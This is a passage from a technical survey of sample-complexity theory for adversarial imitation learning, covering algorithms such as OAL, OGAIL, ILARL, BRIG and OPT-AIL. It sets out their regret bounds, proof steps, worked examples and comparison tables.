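$$\hat Q_{k,h}(s,a)=\min\Big\{r_{k,h}(s,a)+b_{k,h}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\hat V_{k,h+1}(s')\big],\;H-h+1\Big\},$$

where $\hat P$ holds the observed transition frequencies and $\hat V_{k,h}(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q_{k,h}(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi_k$. The bonus $b_{k,h}(s,a)$ is proportional to $H\sqrt{S/n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. It makes up for the error in $\hat P$, so that with high probability the estimates are too high rather than too low. Acting on such estimates is called optimism. It leads the learner to try actions whose consequences it doesn't know yet.

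The two updates are

$$\pi_{k+1,h}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{k,h}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\hat Q_{k,h}(s,a)},$$

$$r_{k+1,h}(s,a)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(r_{k,h}(s,a)+\alpha\big(\hat d^{E}_h(s,a)-\hat d^{\pi_k}_h(s,a)\big)\Big),$$

with step sizes $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln A/(H^2K)}$ and $\alpha=\sqrt{SA/(2K)}$. Both are forms of mirror descent. The first shifts probability towards actions with high estimated value. The second raises the reward wherever the expert goes more often than the learner and lowers it where the learner goes more often. To find $\hat d^{\pi_k}$, the algorithm runs $\pi_k$ through the estimated transitions. (A formula in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign in the reward update, which would encourage the learner to drift away from the expert. The algorithm listing has the correct sign.)

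The learner chooses the new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ in response to $r_k$ but will face $r_{k+1}$ in the next episode, so the two players in effect move at the same time.

### Why two no-regret players are enough

Take any reward $r$ in the class. Adding and subtracting $r_k$ and $\hat d^{E}$ splits the learner's total shortfall under $r$ into three sums:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle r,d^{E}-d^{\pi_k}\rangle=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle r_k,d^{E}-d^{\pi_k}\rangle+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle r-r_k,\hat d^{E}-d^{\pi_k}\rangle+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle r-r_k,d^{E}-\hat d^{E}\rangle.$$

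The first sum is $K$ times policy error. Since the expert is a single policy, the sum is at most the learner's hindsight regret, its shortfall from the best single policy over the sequence $r_1,\dots,r_K$. The second sum is at most the regret of the reward player, measured against the estimated expert. The third only involves the error in the demonstrations. Taking the worst $r$ in the class gives

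$$\text{apprenticeship regret}\le\text{Reg}_{\pi}(K)+\text{Reg}_{r}(K)+2K\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big|\langle r,d^{E}-\hat d^{E}\rangle\big|,$$

where $\text{Reg}_\pi$ is the policy player's hindsight regret and $\text{Reg}_r$ is the reward player's regret. Shani and colleagues reach the same inequality by a longer route, adapting an argument about two-player games by Abernethy and Wang. The direct split is close to the one that Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024), in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, use for a single unknown cost.

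Ignoring logarithms, the theorem for OAL bounds apprenticeship regret, with high probability, by a constant times

$$\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}+K\sqrt{\frac{H^3SA}{N}}.$$

After division by $K$, the first term shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ but the second stays fixed, so more practice can't make up for too few demonstrations. If $N$ grows in proportion to $K$, the undivided bound grows only as $\sqrt K$.

The demonstration term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples can be from its expectation. The reward class is a box with $2^{HSA}$ corners. Because value is linear in the reward, the inequality only needs to be applied at the corners, and the logarithm of their number contributes the factor $HSA$.

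The reward player's regret also has two sources. Its gradient steps contribute about $H\sqrt{SAK}$, and errors in the estimated transitions, which it uses to calculate the learner's occupancy, contribute about $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$. The second term is larger by a factor of $H\sqrt S$, so most of the reward player's regret comes from not knowing the environment rather than from choosing the reward.

### Adversarial decision processes and hindsight regret

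An adversarial Markov decision process has fixed transition probabilities, but its rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. The learner chooses its policy $\pi_k$ before it can respond to the reward $r_k$. According to Shani and colleagues, Neu, György and Szepesvári gave guarantees for such processes with known transitions in 2010, and later work by Cai and colleagues and by Efroni and colleagues covered unknown transitions. OAL's policy player uses their methods, with the reward player as the adversary.

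In a general adversarial process, the learner may see only the rewards of the actions it took and have to estimate the rest. This is called bandit feedback. Imitation is easier in this respect because the algorithm constructs the inferred reward and can look it up for every state and action. It only has to explore to learn the transitions. The true reward stays hidden, but the policy player does not need it.

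No learner can promise to do as well as the best policy for each reward if it has to commit first. Hindsight regret is a more modest standard, and it is enough for imitation because

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{E}_{r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}\big)\le\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{\pi}_{r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}\big)\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{*}_{r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}\big).$$

The left side is $K$ times policy error, the middle is hindsight regret, and the right side is the sum of the per-round optimality gaps. The first inequality holds for any fixed expert, including one that acts randomly or badly. The right side allows a different comparator policy in every round, although every expert in this setting is a fixed policy.

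The sum of the per-round optimality gaps can be large even when policy error and hindsight regret are both zero. Suppose a task has one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. The rewards alternate between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for 100 rounds, and the expert always plays $a$, so it earns 50. A learner that picks each action with probability one half also earns 50 on average, as does the best single action in hindsight, so the learner's policy error and hindsight regret are both zero. Playing the best action in every round would earn 100, so the per-round optimality gaps add up to 50.

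| Learner | Total reward | Policy error | Hindsight regret | Sum of per-round optimality gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| OAL's policy update, starting from uniform | 48.5 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 51.5 |
| Best response to the previous reward | 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Best response to the current reward | 100 | −0.5 | −50 | 0 |

In the second row, $\eta$ is about 0.118, the value from OAL's formula. Each update shifts some probability to the action that was just rewarded, and the reward then moves to the other action, but the small step size limits the loss to 1.5. A learner that plays $b$ in the first round and then best-responds to the previous reward chooses the wrong action in every round.

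A learner could exploit the alternation because it is predictable, but not if a fair coin decides each reward after the learner has committed to an action. Every learner then earns 50 on average, and the per-round gaps add up to 50 on average. The best single action in hindsight beats the learner by only about 4, and the expert has no expected lead.

The uniform learner still imitates poorly. If the true reward is $(1,0)$, its imitation gap is 0.5 even though its policy error is zero, because a reward player that keeps alternating has large regret.

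### How the policy player achieves its rate

The bound on hindsight regret extends the performance difference lemma to estimated Q-values. For any fixed comparator $\pi$,

$$\begin{aligned}V^{\pi}_{r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}={}&\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_h}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_h(a\mid s)-\pi_{k,h}(a\mid s)\big)\hat Q_{k,h}(s,a)\Big]\\&-\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}_h}\big[\Delta_{k,h}(s,a)\big]+\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_k}_h}\big[\Delta_{k,h}(s,a)\big],\end{aligned}$$

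where $\Delta_{k,h}$ is the amount by which $\hat Q_{k,h}$ exceeds the immediate reward plus the expected next value $\hat V_{k,h+1}$ under the true transitions. Optimism makes $\Delta_{k,h}$ nonnegative, so the second sum can only help. The third sum is at most twice the bonuses that the learner meets along its own path.

In the first sum, the states come from the comparator's episodes, and their distribution $d^{\pi}_h$ is the same in every round. The proof can therefore add up the rounds separately for each state. Within a state, the policy update is the exponential-weights method, a standard no-regret algorithm for choosing among $A$ options. Its regret there is at most

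$$\frac{\ln A}{\eta}+\frac{\eta KH^2}{2}=H\sqrt{2K\ln A},$$

and over $H$ steps the total is at most $H^2\sqrt{2K\ln A}$. If the comparator changed from round to round, the states and the preferred actions would change with it, and this argument would fail.

An action that the learner has tried $n$ times in one state at one step contributes bonuses totalling about $H\sqrt S\,(1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n)$, which is at most $2H\sqrt{Sn}$. The $HK$ visits are shared among $HSA$ combinations of step, state and action. The total over all combinations is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and is then of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, which is the first term of OAL's bound.

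The bonus for a state and action depends on how often the learner has tried that action in that state, but not on the reward. Experience from the first episode therefore reduces the uncertainty in every later one, even if the reward has changed.

### Experiments on exploration and control

Whether an imitator should explore at all is debatable. With unlimited demonstrations and a small number of states, the learner can copy the expert's action in each state without exploring. Abbeel and Ng argued in 2005 that a learner that also observes the true costs does not need to explore if it has enough expert data. Shani and colleagues point out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ expert trajectories, whereas OAL's theorem covers any number.

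Shani and colleagues compared OAL with and without the bonus on a chain of 32 steps. At each step the learner can try to stay in the first of two states or leave for the second, from which it never returns. The expert always tries to stay, but with some probability it moves to the second state anyway. They ran both versions for 10,000 episodes with different numbers of demonstrations, and apprenticeship regret was consistently lower with the bonus.

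Building the initial transition model from the demonstrations helped almost as much as exploration when the expert was rarely thrown out. It helped little when the expert was thrown out often, because few demonstrations were then in the first state at later steps. This supports exploring when expert data miss parts of the environment, though the chain is a small task and similar chains are standard examples of hard exploration.

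A second test compared OAL with behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy the expert's actions. Each episode began in one of 50 states. In states missing from the demonstrations, the cloned policy chose actions at random. OAL started from the cloned policy and had much lower regret when there were few demonstrations, but this advantage almost disappeared once the demonstrations covered most of the starting states.

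For continuous control, Shani and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and tested OAL on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, with 10 expert trajectories per task. They compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's and uses the classifier's output as the reward. OAL did better than GAIL overall, whether its cost was a neural network or a linear function of the state features. The linear version did almost as well as the neural one, which suggests that a simple reward class can produce good behaviour even if it may not contain the true reward.

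All three methods did better with MDPO, a policy optimiser built around the mirror-descent step, than with TRPO, an older optimiser that only approximates the step. But MDPO also reuses old data, which TRPO doesn't, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the step. The robot experiments support the general scheme of small simultaneous updates, but they don't test the optimistic algorithm that the theorem covers, because the deep version of OAL has no exploration bonus.

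### Linear models of the environment

A bound that grows with the number of states is useless when the states are camera images or joint angles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, replace the table with a linear mixture model,

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a,s')^{\top}\theta_h,$$

with known features $\phi$ and an unknown vector $\theta_h$ of $d$ numbers for each step. The rewards are also linear, in a second set of $d$ features. Their algorithm is called OGAP in this version of the paper and OGAIL in later work. It has the same structure as OAL, with optimistic evaluation, a mirror-descent step for the policy and a projected gradient step for the reward. Its apprenticeship regret is of order

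$$H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt K+\frac{KH^{3/2}d}{\sqrt N},$$

again without logarithms. The number of features has replaced the number of states, and the $\sqrt K$ rate is unchanged.

Liu and colleagues also treat an offline problem, in which the learner can't act in the environment but has a second dataset of transitions from another source. Optimism would be harmful here, because the learner can't collect new data to correct value estimates that are too high. Their offline algorithm is therefore pessimistic and lowers the value estimates where data are scarce. If the second dataset covers the expert's behaviour well, the error shrinks with the square root of each dataset's size. Otherwise, part of the error remains.

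Viano and colleagues work with a different linear model, the linear MDP:

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),m_h(s')\rangle.$$

The features no longer involve the next state, but the unknown $m_h$ has a separate vector for every possible next state, so no algorithm can estimate it in full when there are infinitely many states. An algorithm can instead use regression to predict the expected next value, which is linear in $\phi(s,a)$ for any given value function. These predictions have to be reliable for every value function that might arise during the run. Mirror descent makes this difficult because its policies depend on the sum of all earlier Q-estimates, which makes the set of value functions it might produce very large.

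### Moving before or after the reward

The solution in Viano and colleagues' first algorithm, ILARL (imitation learning via adversarial reinforcement learning), is to hold the policy fixed for a block of $\tau$ episodes and evaluate it using data from that block alone. While the policy is fixed, the set of possible value functions stays small. Longer blocks give better estimates but leave fewer opportunities to update the policy. In the finite-horizon version, with $H$ and $d$ left out, hindsight regret is roughly

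$$\sqrt{\tau K}+\frac{K}{\sqrt\tau}.$$

The first term comes from updating the policy only $K/\tau$ times and the second from estimating with only $\tau$ episodes. They balance at $\tau=\sqrt K$, where both are $K^{3/4}$. The average error therefore shrinks as $K^{-1/4}$, and reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ interactions.

ILARL itself is for the discounted infinite-horizon setting and has the same dependence on $\varepsilon$. The previous result in that setting, by Viano and others in 2022, needed $1/\varepsilon^5$ interactions and assumed persistent excitation, which ILARL does not. This strong assumption requires every policy tried during learning to produce data in every direction of the feature space. A deterministic policy in a tabular problem violates it because the policy never takes some actions.

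A second algorithm, BRIG (best response imitation learning), is for finite horizons and changes the order of moves. The reward player updates first, and the learner chooses its policy knowing the next reward. MWAL uses the same order, but in BRIG the learner must also estimate the transitions. BRIG relies on LSVI-UCB, an optimistic algorithm designed for a single fixed reward. In each round, BRIG uses all earlier data to recompute the Q-estimates under the new reward, then picks the action with the highest estimate in every state.

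Knowing the reward simplifies the proof in two ways. First, in the equation for the policy player, the first sum compares the comparator's actions with the learner's under the learner's own estimates. A learner that picks the best estimated action makes this sum zero or negative, leaving only the bonuses. Second, the value functions depend only on the current regression, not on a long history of estimates, so the algorithm can reuse old data. BRIG has hindsight regret of order $H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt K$ and needs about $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. The finite-horizon version of ILARL needs about $H^6d^3\log A/\varepsilon^4$. At an accuracy of 0.1, the difference in the power of $\varepsilon$ alone reduces the number of episodes by a factor of 100.

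Viano and colleagues state BRIG's bound for one fixed comparator, but their proof doesn't require it to be fixed. Each round's term in the first sum is zero or negative, so the comparator in each round can be the best policy for that round's reward. The same argument therefore bounds the sum of the per-round optimality gaps. A learner that commits to a policy before seeing the round's reward cannot, in general, guarantee such a bound.

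If the learner doesn't know the next reward, LSVI-UCB's regret can grow in proportion to $K$. In the alternating example, a learner that best-responds to the last reward it saw earns nothing in 100 rounds. Mirror descent avoids this because it responds more slowly.

BRIG sees the reward first and reaches $1/\varepsilon^2$, but OAL and OGAIL reach the same rate without doing so, using mirror descent in simpler models. Viano and colleagues note that Sherman and colleagues, in concurrent work, achieved the best possible dependence on $K$ for adversarial costs in finite-horizon linear MDPs. ILARL's rate is slower because it uses blocks of fresh data.

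Viano and colleagues tested ILARL on a two-dimensional navigation task in which the learner must cross a square while avoiding a costly area in the middle. The expert chose a random action half the time. With one demonstration, every adversarial or inverse method they tried did better than behavioural cloning. With two demonstrations, only ILARL and one other method beat behavioural cloning. ILARL matched the expert in both cases and needed the fewest interactions, although the task's transitions are not linear in the features. They compared BRIG with ILARL only on a one-step problem, where BRIG learned faster.

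### Which techniques carry over

The exploration bonuses transfer to imitation most easily, because they measure uncertainty about transitions and the transitions don't change. Mirror descent also transfers, since its guarantee holds for arbitrary rewards, including rewards that depend on the learner's earlier policies, as the inferred rewards do. The tools for bandit feedback are unnecessary when the algorithm has access to the whole reward function, which is why Viano and colleagues obtained a simpler method.

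LSVI-UCB, an algorithm for a fixed reward, also works with changing rewards if the learner sees the next reward in advance. According to Viano and colleagues, its refinement LSVI-UCB++ fails even then. If it worked, it would need fewer interactions by a factor of $dH$. An algorithm that speeds up ordinary reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily speed up imitation.

The infinite-horizon analysis also doesn't work with best responses. Without a last step to work backwards from, the algorithm updates its Q-estimate once per round, starting from the previous estimate. The analysis then has to bound how much the learner's occupancy changes between rounds. Mirror descent changes the policy gradually, so the occupancy changes gradually too. But a greedy policy can switch actions in every state at once after a tiny change in the estimates, and the proof cannot bound the resulting change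 in occupancy.

### Infinite horizons at the faster rate

*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) removed the need for blocks of fresh data. In its setting, an episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, so it lasts $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. An adversary may change the rewards after each episode, and the learner sets its policy before it sees the reward.

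In this setting, bonuses alone can make the value estimates grow without limit. Most algorithms prevent this by capping the estimates, but the policy then depends on the entire history of capping. Moulin and colleagues instead add an imaginary state, called heaven, that gives the maximum reward forever. In the learner's model, each action leads to heaven with a probability that rises with the uncertainty about that action. A very uncertain action therefore gets a high but bounded value, and no capping is needed. The idea of adding such a state goes back to Rmax, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002.

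The algorithm also restarts from a uniform policy whenever the data have become substantially more informative, which happens only a logarithmic number of times. Between restarts, one vector of $d$ numbers and one $d\times d$ matrix describe the policy completely. The set of possible value functions stays small, so the algorithm can use all its data at once. The imaginary state adds little to the regret. The probability of going there is at most a constant times the square of the bonus, plus a small term that the algorithm's settings control. The squared bonuses add up to an amount that grows only logarithmically with the data. Hindsight regret is of order

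$$\sqrt{d^3H^3K}+\sqrt{dH^{9/2}K\log A}.$$

Moulin and colleagues apply this to a harder kind of imitation, where the demonstrations contain only reward features and not the expert's actions. One of their examples is learning to drive from a video that shows how the car moves but not what the driver does. As in ILARL, projected gradient descent picks the rewards, which requires only the average features of the expert and the learner. The table gives interaction and expert sample complexity, omitting logarithmic factors. For the two discounted algorithms, $H$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$, and $W$ is the largest allowed size of the reward weights.

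| Algorithm | Environment | Policy update | Interactions | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAL | tabular | mirror descent | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| OGAIL | linear mixture | mirror descent | $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| ILARL | linear MDP, discounted | mirror descent in blocks | $H^8d^3/\varepsilon^4$ | $H^2d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| BRIG | linear MDP | best response to the next reward | $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2d/\varepsilon^2$ |
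| Moulin and colleagues | linear MDP, discounted | mirror descent with restarts | $H^{9/2}d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $W^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ (feature samples) |

A comparison by Viano and colleagues lists $H^2S/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations for OAL, fewer than OAL's own theorem requires. The last row gives the number of individual feature samples from the expert, while the other rows give the number of trajectories.

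Moulin and colleagues also prove two lower bounds for imitation from features alone. Even with unlimited expert data, some problems need at least on the order of $dH^2/\varepsilon^2$ interactions. Their construction has a good state and a bad state. The learner can tell from the data which state the expert prefers but not which action leads there, so it has to try the actions to find out. The upper bound therefore has the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon$ and could be improved by at most a factor of $d^2H^{5/2}$.

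Even with unlimited interaction, some problems need on the order of $W^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ expert samples, which matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. In these problems, the expert spends slightly more than half its time in the good state. Identifying that state is like detecting a small bias in a coin, and takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations.

These lower bounds depend on the expert's actions being hidden, although Li and colleagues describe them as applying to all imitation learning in discounted linear MDPs. When the demonstrations include actions, behavioural cloning can work without interaction, and about $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations can be enough if the expert is deterministic. When the demonstrations show only features, the lower bound on expert samples holds even for a deterministic expert.

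## OPT-AIL: general function approximation with a new reward each round

OAL and its linear successors explore by adding bonuses computed from visit counts or from a covariance matrix of known features. Neither is readily available for a neural network. OPT-AIL (optimization-based adversarial imitation learning) explores without explicit bonuses, and its guarantee covers general classes of reward functions and Q-functions. Xu and colleagues, who proposed the algorithm, describe this guarantee as the first of its kind for adversarial imitation.

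OPT-AIL takes its policy update from MEX, an algorithm that Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Maximize to Explore* for reinforcement learning with one known reward. The proof that OPT-AIL has small policy error follows the proof that MEX has small regret almost line by line, so comparing the two proofs shows what is lost when the reward changes.

### One round of the algorithm

OPT-AIL needs $N$ demonstrations, a reward class $\mathcal{R}$ and a class $\mathcal{Q}$ of candidate Q-functions, such as all networks of a given shape. Round $k$ has four steps:

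1. Run the previous policy $\pi_{k-1}$ for one episode and add the trajectory to the dataset.
2. Choose the inferred reward $r_k$ with a no-regret method, using the losses from all earlier rounds. A reward's loss in one round is the total reward it gives to that round's trajectory, minus the average total it gives to the demonstrations.
3. Find the Q-function $Q_k$ in $\mathcal{Q}$ that minimises $B_k(Q)-\lambda\max_a Q_1(s_1,a)$. Here $B_k(Q)$ estimates the squared Bellman error of $Q$ under $r_k$, and $\lambda$ is a positive weight.
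4. Let $\pi_k$ be the greedy policy for $Q_k$.

After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns one of its policies at random. The learner receives $r_k$ before it chooses $\pi_k$, as in MWAL and BRIG.

The error estimate in step 3 uses every stored trajectory $i$:

$$E_{k,h}(Q_h,Q_{h+1})=\sum_{i<k}\big(Q_h(s_{i,h},a_{i,h})-y_{i,h}\big)^2,\qquad y_{i,h}=\max_{a}Q_{h+1}(s_{i,h+1},a)+r_{k,h}(s_{i,h},a_{i,h}),$$

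$$B_k(Q)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[E_{k,h}(Q_h,Q_{h+1})-\min_{Q'_h\in\mathcal{Q}_h}E_{k,h}(Q'_h,Q_{h+1})\Big].$$

The subtraction removes the part of the squared error caused by random transitions. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. Its correct Q-value is 0.5, but the squared difference from each observed outcome is 0.25. An estimate of 0.8 has an average squared difference of 0.34. Subtracting the unavoidable 0.25 leaves 0.09, the square of the estimate's error, 0.3.

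The term with $\lambda$ produces optimism. Suppose the learner has tried an action $n$ times in the first state, and the reward plus the next state's value averaged $y$. If the function class is rich enough and the later values stay fixed, this action contributes $n(Q-y)^2$ to the error. Raising its Q-value to $y+\lambda/(2n)$ then gives the best trade-off between fit and optimism. The minimisation raises the Q-value of only the action with the largest $y+\lambda/(4n)$, and the greedy policy picks that action.

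With $\lambda=10$, an action that averaged 4.8 over 5 tries beats one that averaged 5 over 100 tries. If its average stays at 4.8, it loses this advantage after about a dozen tries. The effect resembles a bonus for rarely tried actions, but the algorithm doesn't need to count how often each action has been tried.

MEX maximises the same expression with the opposite sign and a different scale. Earlier algorithms for general function classes searched for the most optimistic Q-function within a confidence set, or sampled from a complicated probability distribution over hypotheses. MEX needs only one unconstrained optimisation per round, with a weight that stays fixed.

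### Relabelling

The formula for $E_{k,h}$ relabels every old transition with the current reward $r_k$, including transitions collected in rounds when the inferred reward was different. Relabelling requires no further interaction with the environment, because the algorithm can evaluate $r_k$ at any stored state and action. MEX does not need relabelling, because its stored rewards remain correct.

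Suppose the learner has tried an action ten times, five times when the inferred reward for it was 1 and five times when it was 0. The current reward for the action is 1. A Q-function fitted to the old labels would estimate 0.5, while relabelling changes the reward in all ten samples to 1. The next states in the data need no correction because the transition probabilities have not changed.

### The proof that policy error is small

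The proof first replaces the expert with the best policy for each round's reward, which can only increase the gap. It then adds and subtracts the value that $Q_k$ predicts for the first state:

$$V^{E}_{r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}\le\underbrace{V^{*}_{r_k}-\max_aQ_{k,1}(s_1,a)}_{\text{optimism term}}+\underbrace{\max_aQ_{k,1}(s_1,a)-V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}}_{\text{prediction term}}.$$

The MEX proof starts with the same two terms, but as an equality, because regret already measures the distance from the optimum. OPT-AIL's proof therefore bounds the average optimality gap per round.

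Now let $G_k$ be the true squared Bellman error of $Q_k$ under $r_k$, added up over the policies from earlier rounds:

$$G_k=\sum_{i<k}\mathbb{E}^{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(Q_{k,h}(s_h,a_h)-(\mathcal{T}^{r_k}_hQ_{k,h+1})(s_h,a_h)\big)^2\Big].$$

The class $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the optimal Q-function $Q^*_{r_k}$ by assumption, so $Q_k$ scores at least as well on the objective in step 3. Rearranging that comparison gives

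$$V^{*}_{r_k}-\max_aQ_{k,1}(s_1,a)\le\frac{B_k(Q^{*}_{r_k})-B_k(Q_k)}{\lambda}\le\frac{C}{\lambda}-\frac{G_k}{2\lambda},$$

where $C$ is a statistical error of order $H^4$ times a logarithm. In words, $Q_k$ can fit the old data badly only if it predicts a high value, and so a large $G_k$ lowers the bound on the optimism term.

The prediction term rises with $G_k$. If the environment has a generalized eluder coefficient of $d_{\rm GEC}$, as defined below, then the prediction terms over all rounds add up to at most

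$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_k+\frac{\lambda d_{\rm GEC}}{2}$$

plus smaller terms. In the total, the Bellman errors cancel exactly. What remains is $KC/\lambda+\lambda d_{\rm GEC}/2$, which is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2KC/d_{\rm GEC}}$. Dividing by $K$ gives

$$\text{policy error}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{2C\,d_{\rm GEC}}{K}}.$$

The MEX proof cancels its errors in the same way. With changing rewards, the errors cancel only because both terms involve the Bellman error of $Q_k$ under the current reward $r_k$. If the dataset kept its old rewards, step 3 would control errors under a mixture of past rewards, which would not match the errors in the prediction term.

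### The generalized eluder coefficient

The prediction term equals the sum of the Bellman errors of $Q_k$ along the path of $\pi_k$, by the identity of Foster and Rakhlin. But the algorithm fitted $Q_k$ to data from earlier policies, which may have visited different states. The analysis therefore needs some property of the environment that links the Bellman errors on that data to those along the path of $\pi_k$.

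Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *GEC*, proposed the generalized eluder coefficient for this purpose. It compares the error in predicting the value of a new policy with the training error on past data. A low coefficient means that the learner cannot be badly surprised many times while still fitting its data well. In Xu and colleagues' version, $d_{\rm GEC}$ is the smallest number for which

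$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\max_aQ_{k,1}(s_1,a)-V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}\big)\le\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_k+\frac{d_{\rm GEC}}{2\mu}+\sqrt{d_{\rm GEC}HK}+\epsilon HK$$

holds for every $\mu>0$, every sequence of Q-functions in $\mathcal{Q}$ with their greedy policies, and every sequence of rewards in $\mathcal{R}$. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is a small number fixed in advance. MEX needs the inequality only for every sequence of Q-functions, since its reward never changes. The proof above uses $\mu=1/\lambda$.

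A problem with one state, one step and $A$ actions shows why the reward can change. Let $e_k$ be the error of $Q_k$ under $r_k$ for the action that the learner plays in round $k$, and suppose it has played that action $n_k\ge1$ times before. Those earlier plays contribute $n_ke_k^2$ to $G_k$. For any $\mu>0$,

$$e_k\le\frac{\mu}{2}n_ke_k^2+\frac{1}{2\mu n_k}.$$

For each action, the values of $1/n_k$ add up to at most $1+\log K$, so a coefficient of about $A(1+\log K)$ is enough. The first plays of all the actions together add at most $A$, which the smaller terms cover. The calculation involves no comparison of errors from different rounds, so each $e_k$ can refer to a different reward.

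The same reasoning works in linear MDPs with linear rewards and Q-functions, where every Bellman error is linear in the same features whatever the current reward. Xu and colleagues also list environments with low Bellman eluder dimension, a more general measure of complexity, and cite Zhong and colleagues for all these cases, but Zhong and colleagues assume a fixed reward. When the reward changes, the relevant set of errors in these more general environments includes the errors under every reward in $\mathcal{R}$, and the complexity of this larger set must be checked separately.

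### Assumptions for every reward in the class

MEX and OPT-AIL both assume realizability, which means that $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the optimal Q-function. They also assume Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman operator to any function in $\mathcal{Q}$ gives a function in $\mathcal{Q}$. A second version of MEX learns the transition probabilities instead of Q-values and does not need completeness. OPT-AIL must make both assumptions for every reward it might infer.

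| | MEX, one fixed reward | OPT-AIL, new reward each round |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to bound | regret, equal to the sum of the gaps to the optimum | policy error, at most the average gap to the optimum |
| Stored rewards | always valid | relabelled with $r_k$ |
| Realizability | $\mathcal{Q}$ contains one optimal Q-function | $\mathcal{Q}$ contains $Q^*_r$ for every $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$ |
| Bellman completeness | for one operator | for $\mathcal{T}^r$ with every $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$ |
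| Eluder coefficient | every sequence of Q-functions | every sequence of Q-functions and rewards |
| Statistical error | uniform over $\mathcal{Q}$ | uniform over $\mathcal{Q}$ and $\mathcal{R}$ |

The last row adds the logarithm of a covering number to the bound. The covering number $\mathcal{N}_\rho(\mathcal{R}_h)$ is the smallest number of reward functions for step $h$ needed so that every function in the class is within $\rho$ of at least one of them everywhere. It measures the size of an infinite class, much as counting does for a finite one. The proof for OPT-AIL has the logarithm of $\mathcal{N}_\rho(\mathcal{Q}_h)\,\mathcal{N}_\rho(\mathcal{R}_h)$ where the proof for MEX has the logarithm of the size of $\mathcal{Q}$.

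Changing rewards have a larger effect through completeness, which increases the required size of $\mathcal{Q}$, than through this extra factor. Applying the Bellman operators for all the rewards in $\mathcal{R}$ to any one function $Q_{h+1}$ gives the rewards themselves, all shifted by the same function, and completeness requires $\mathcal{Q}_h$ to contain every result. So $\mathcal{Q}_h$ is at least as large as $\mathcal{R}_h$, apart from a factor of two in $\rho$, and the extra factor can at most roughly double the logarithm. In a one-step problem, MEX can work with a class that contains only the known reward, while OPT-AIL needs a class that contains all of $\mathcal{R}$.

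Viano and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that a more expressive class, such as a larger network, cannot guarantee completeness, which implicitly restricts the dynamics of the environment. Each function added to $\mathcal{Q}$ has its own Bellman updates, which the class must also contain. Xu and colleagues name the completeness assumption as a limitation and point to newer techniques that avoid it for a fixed reward. The conditions on $\mathcal{Q}$ cannot simply be dropped, however, because Viano and colleagues prove that a class containing the true reward is in general not enough for imitation.

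*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) has a similar condition for algorithms that search a class of policies. Its "reward-agnostic policy completeness" measures how well the class can approximate the largest improvement over the current policy, for the worst reward in the reward class. Here too, a condition that ordinary reinforcement learning requires for one reward must hold for every reward in the class.

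### When the reward depends on the data

Standard concentration inequalities bound the difference between an average and its expectation for a function chosen before the data arrive, but OPT-AIL chooses $r_k$ and $Q_k$ after seeing the data. The proof handles this in one way for data the algorithm reuses and in another for data it doesn't.

The demonstrations are the same in every round, so the reward picker could find a reward that happens to fit their random errors. The proof therefore bounds the error for all rewards in a cover at once and then extends the bound to nearby rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the demonstrations misestimate the expert's value under any reward in $\mathcal{R}$ by at most

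$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2\max_h\mathcal{N}_\rho(\mathcal{R}_h)/\delta)}{N}}+2H\rho.$$

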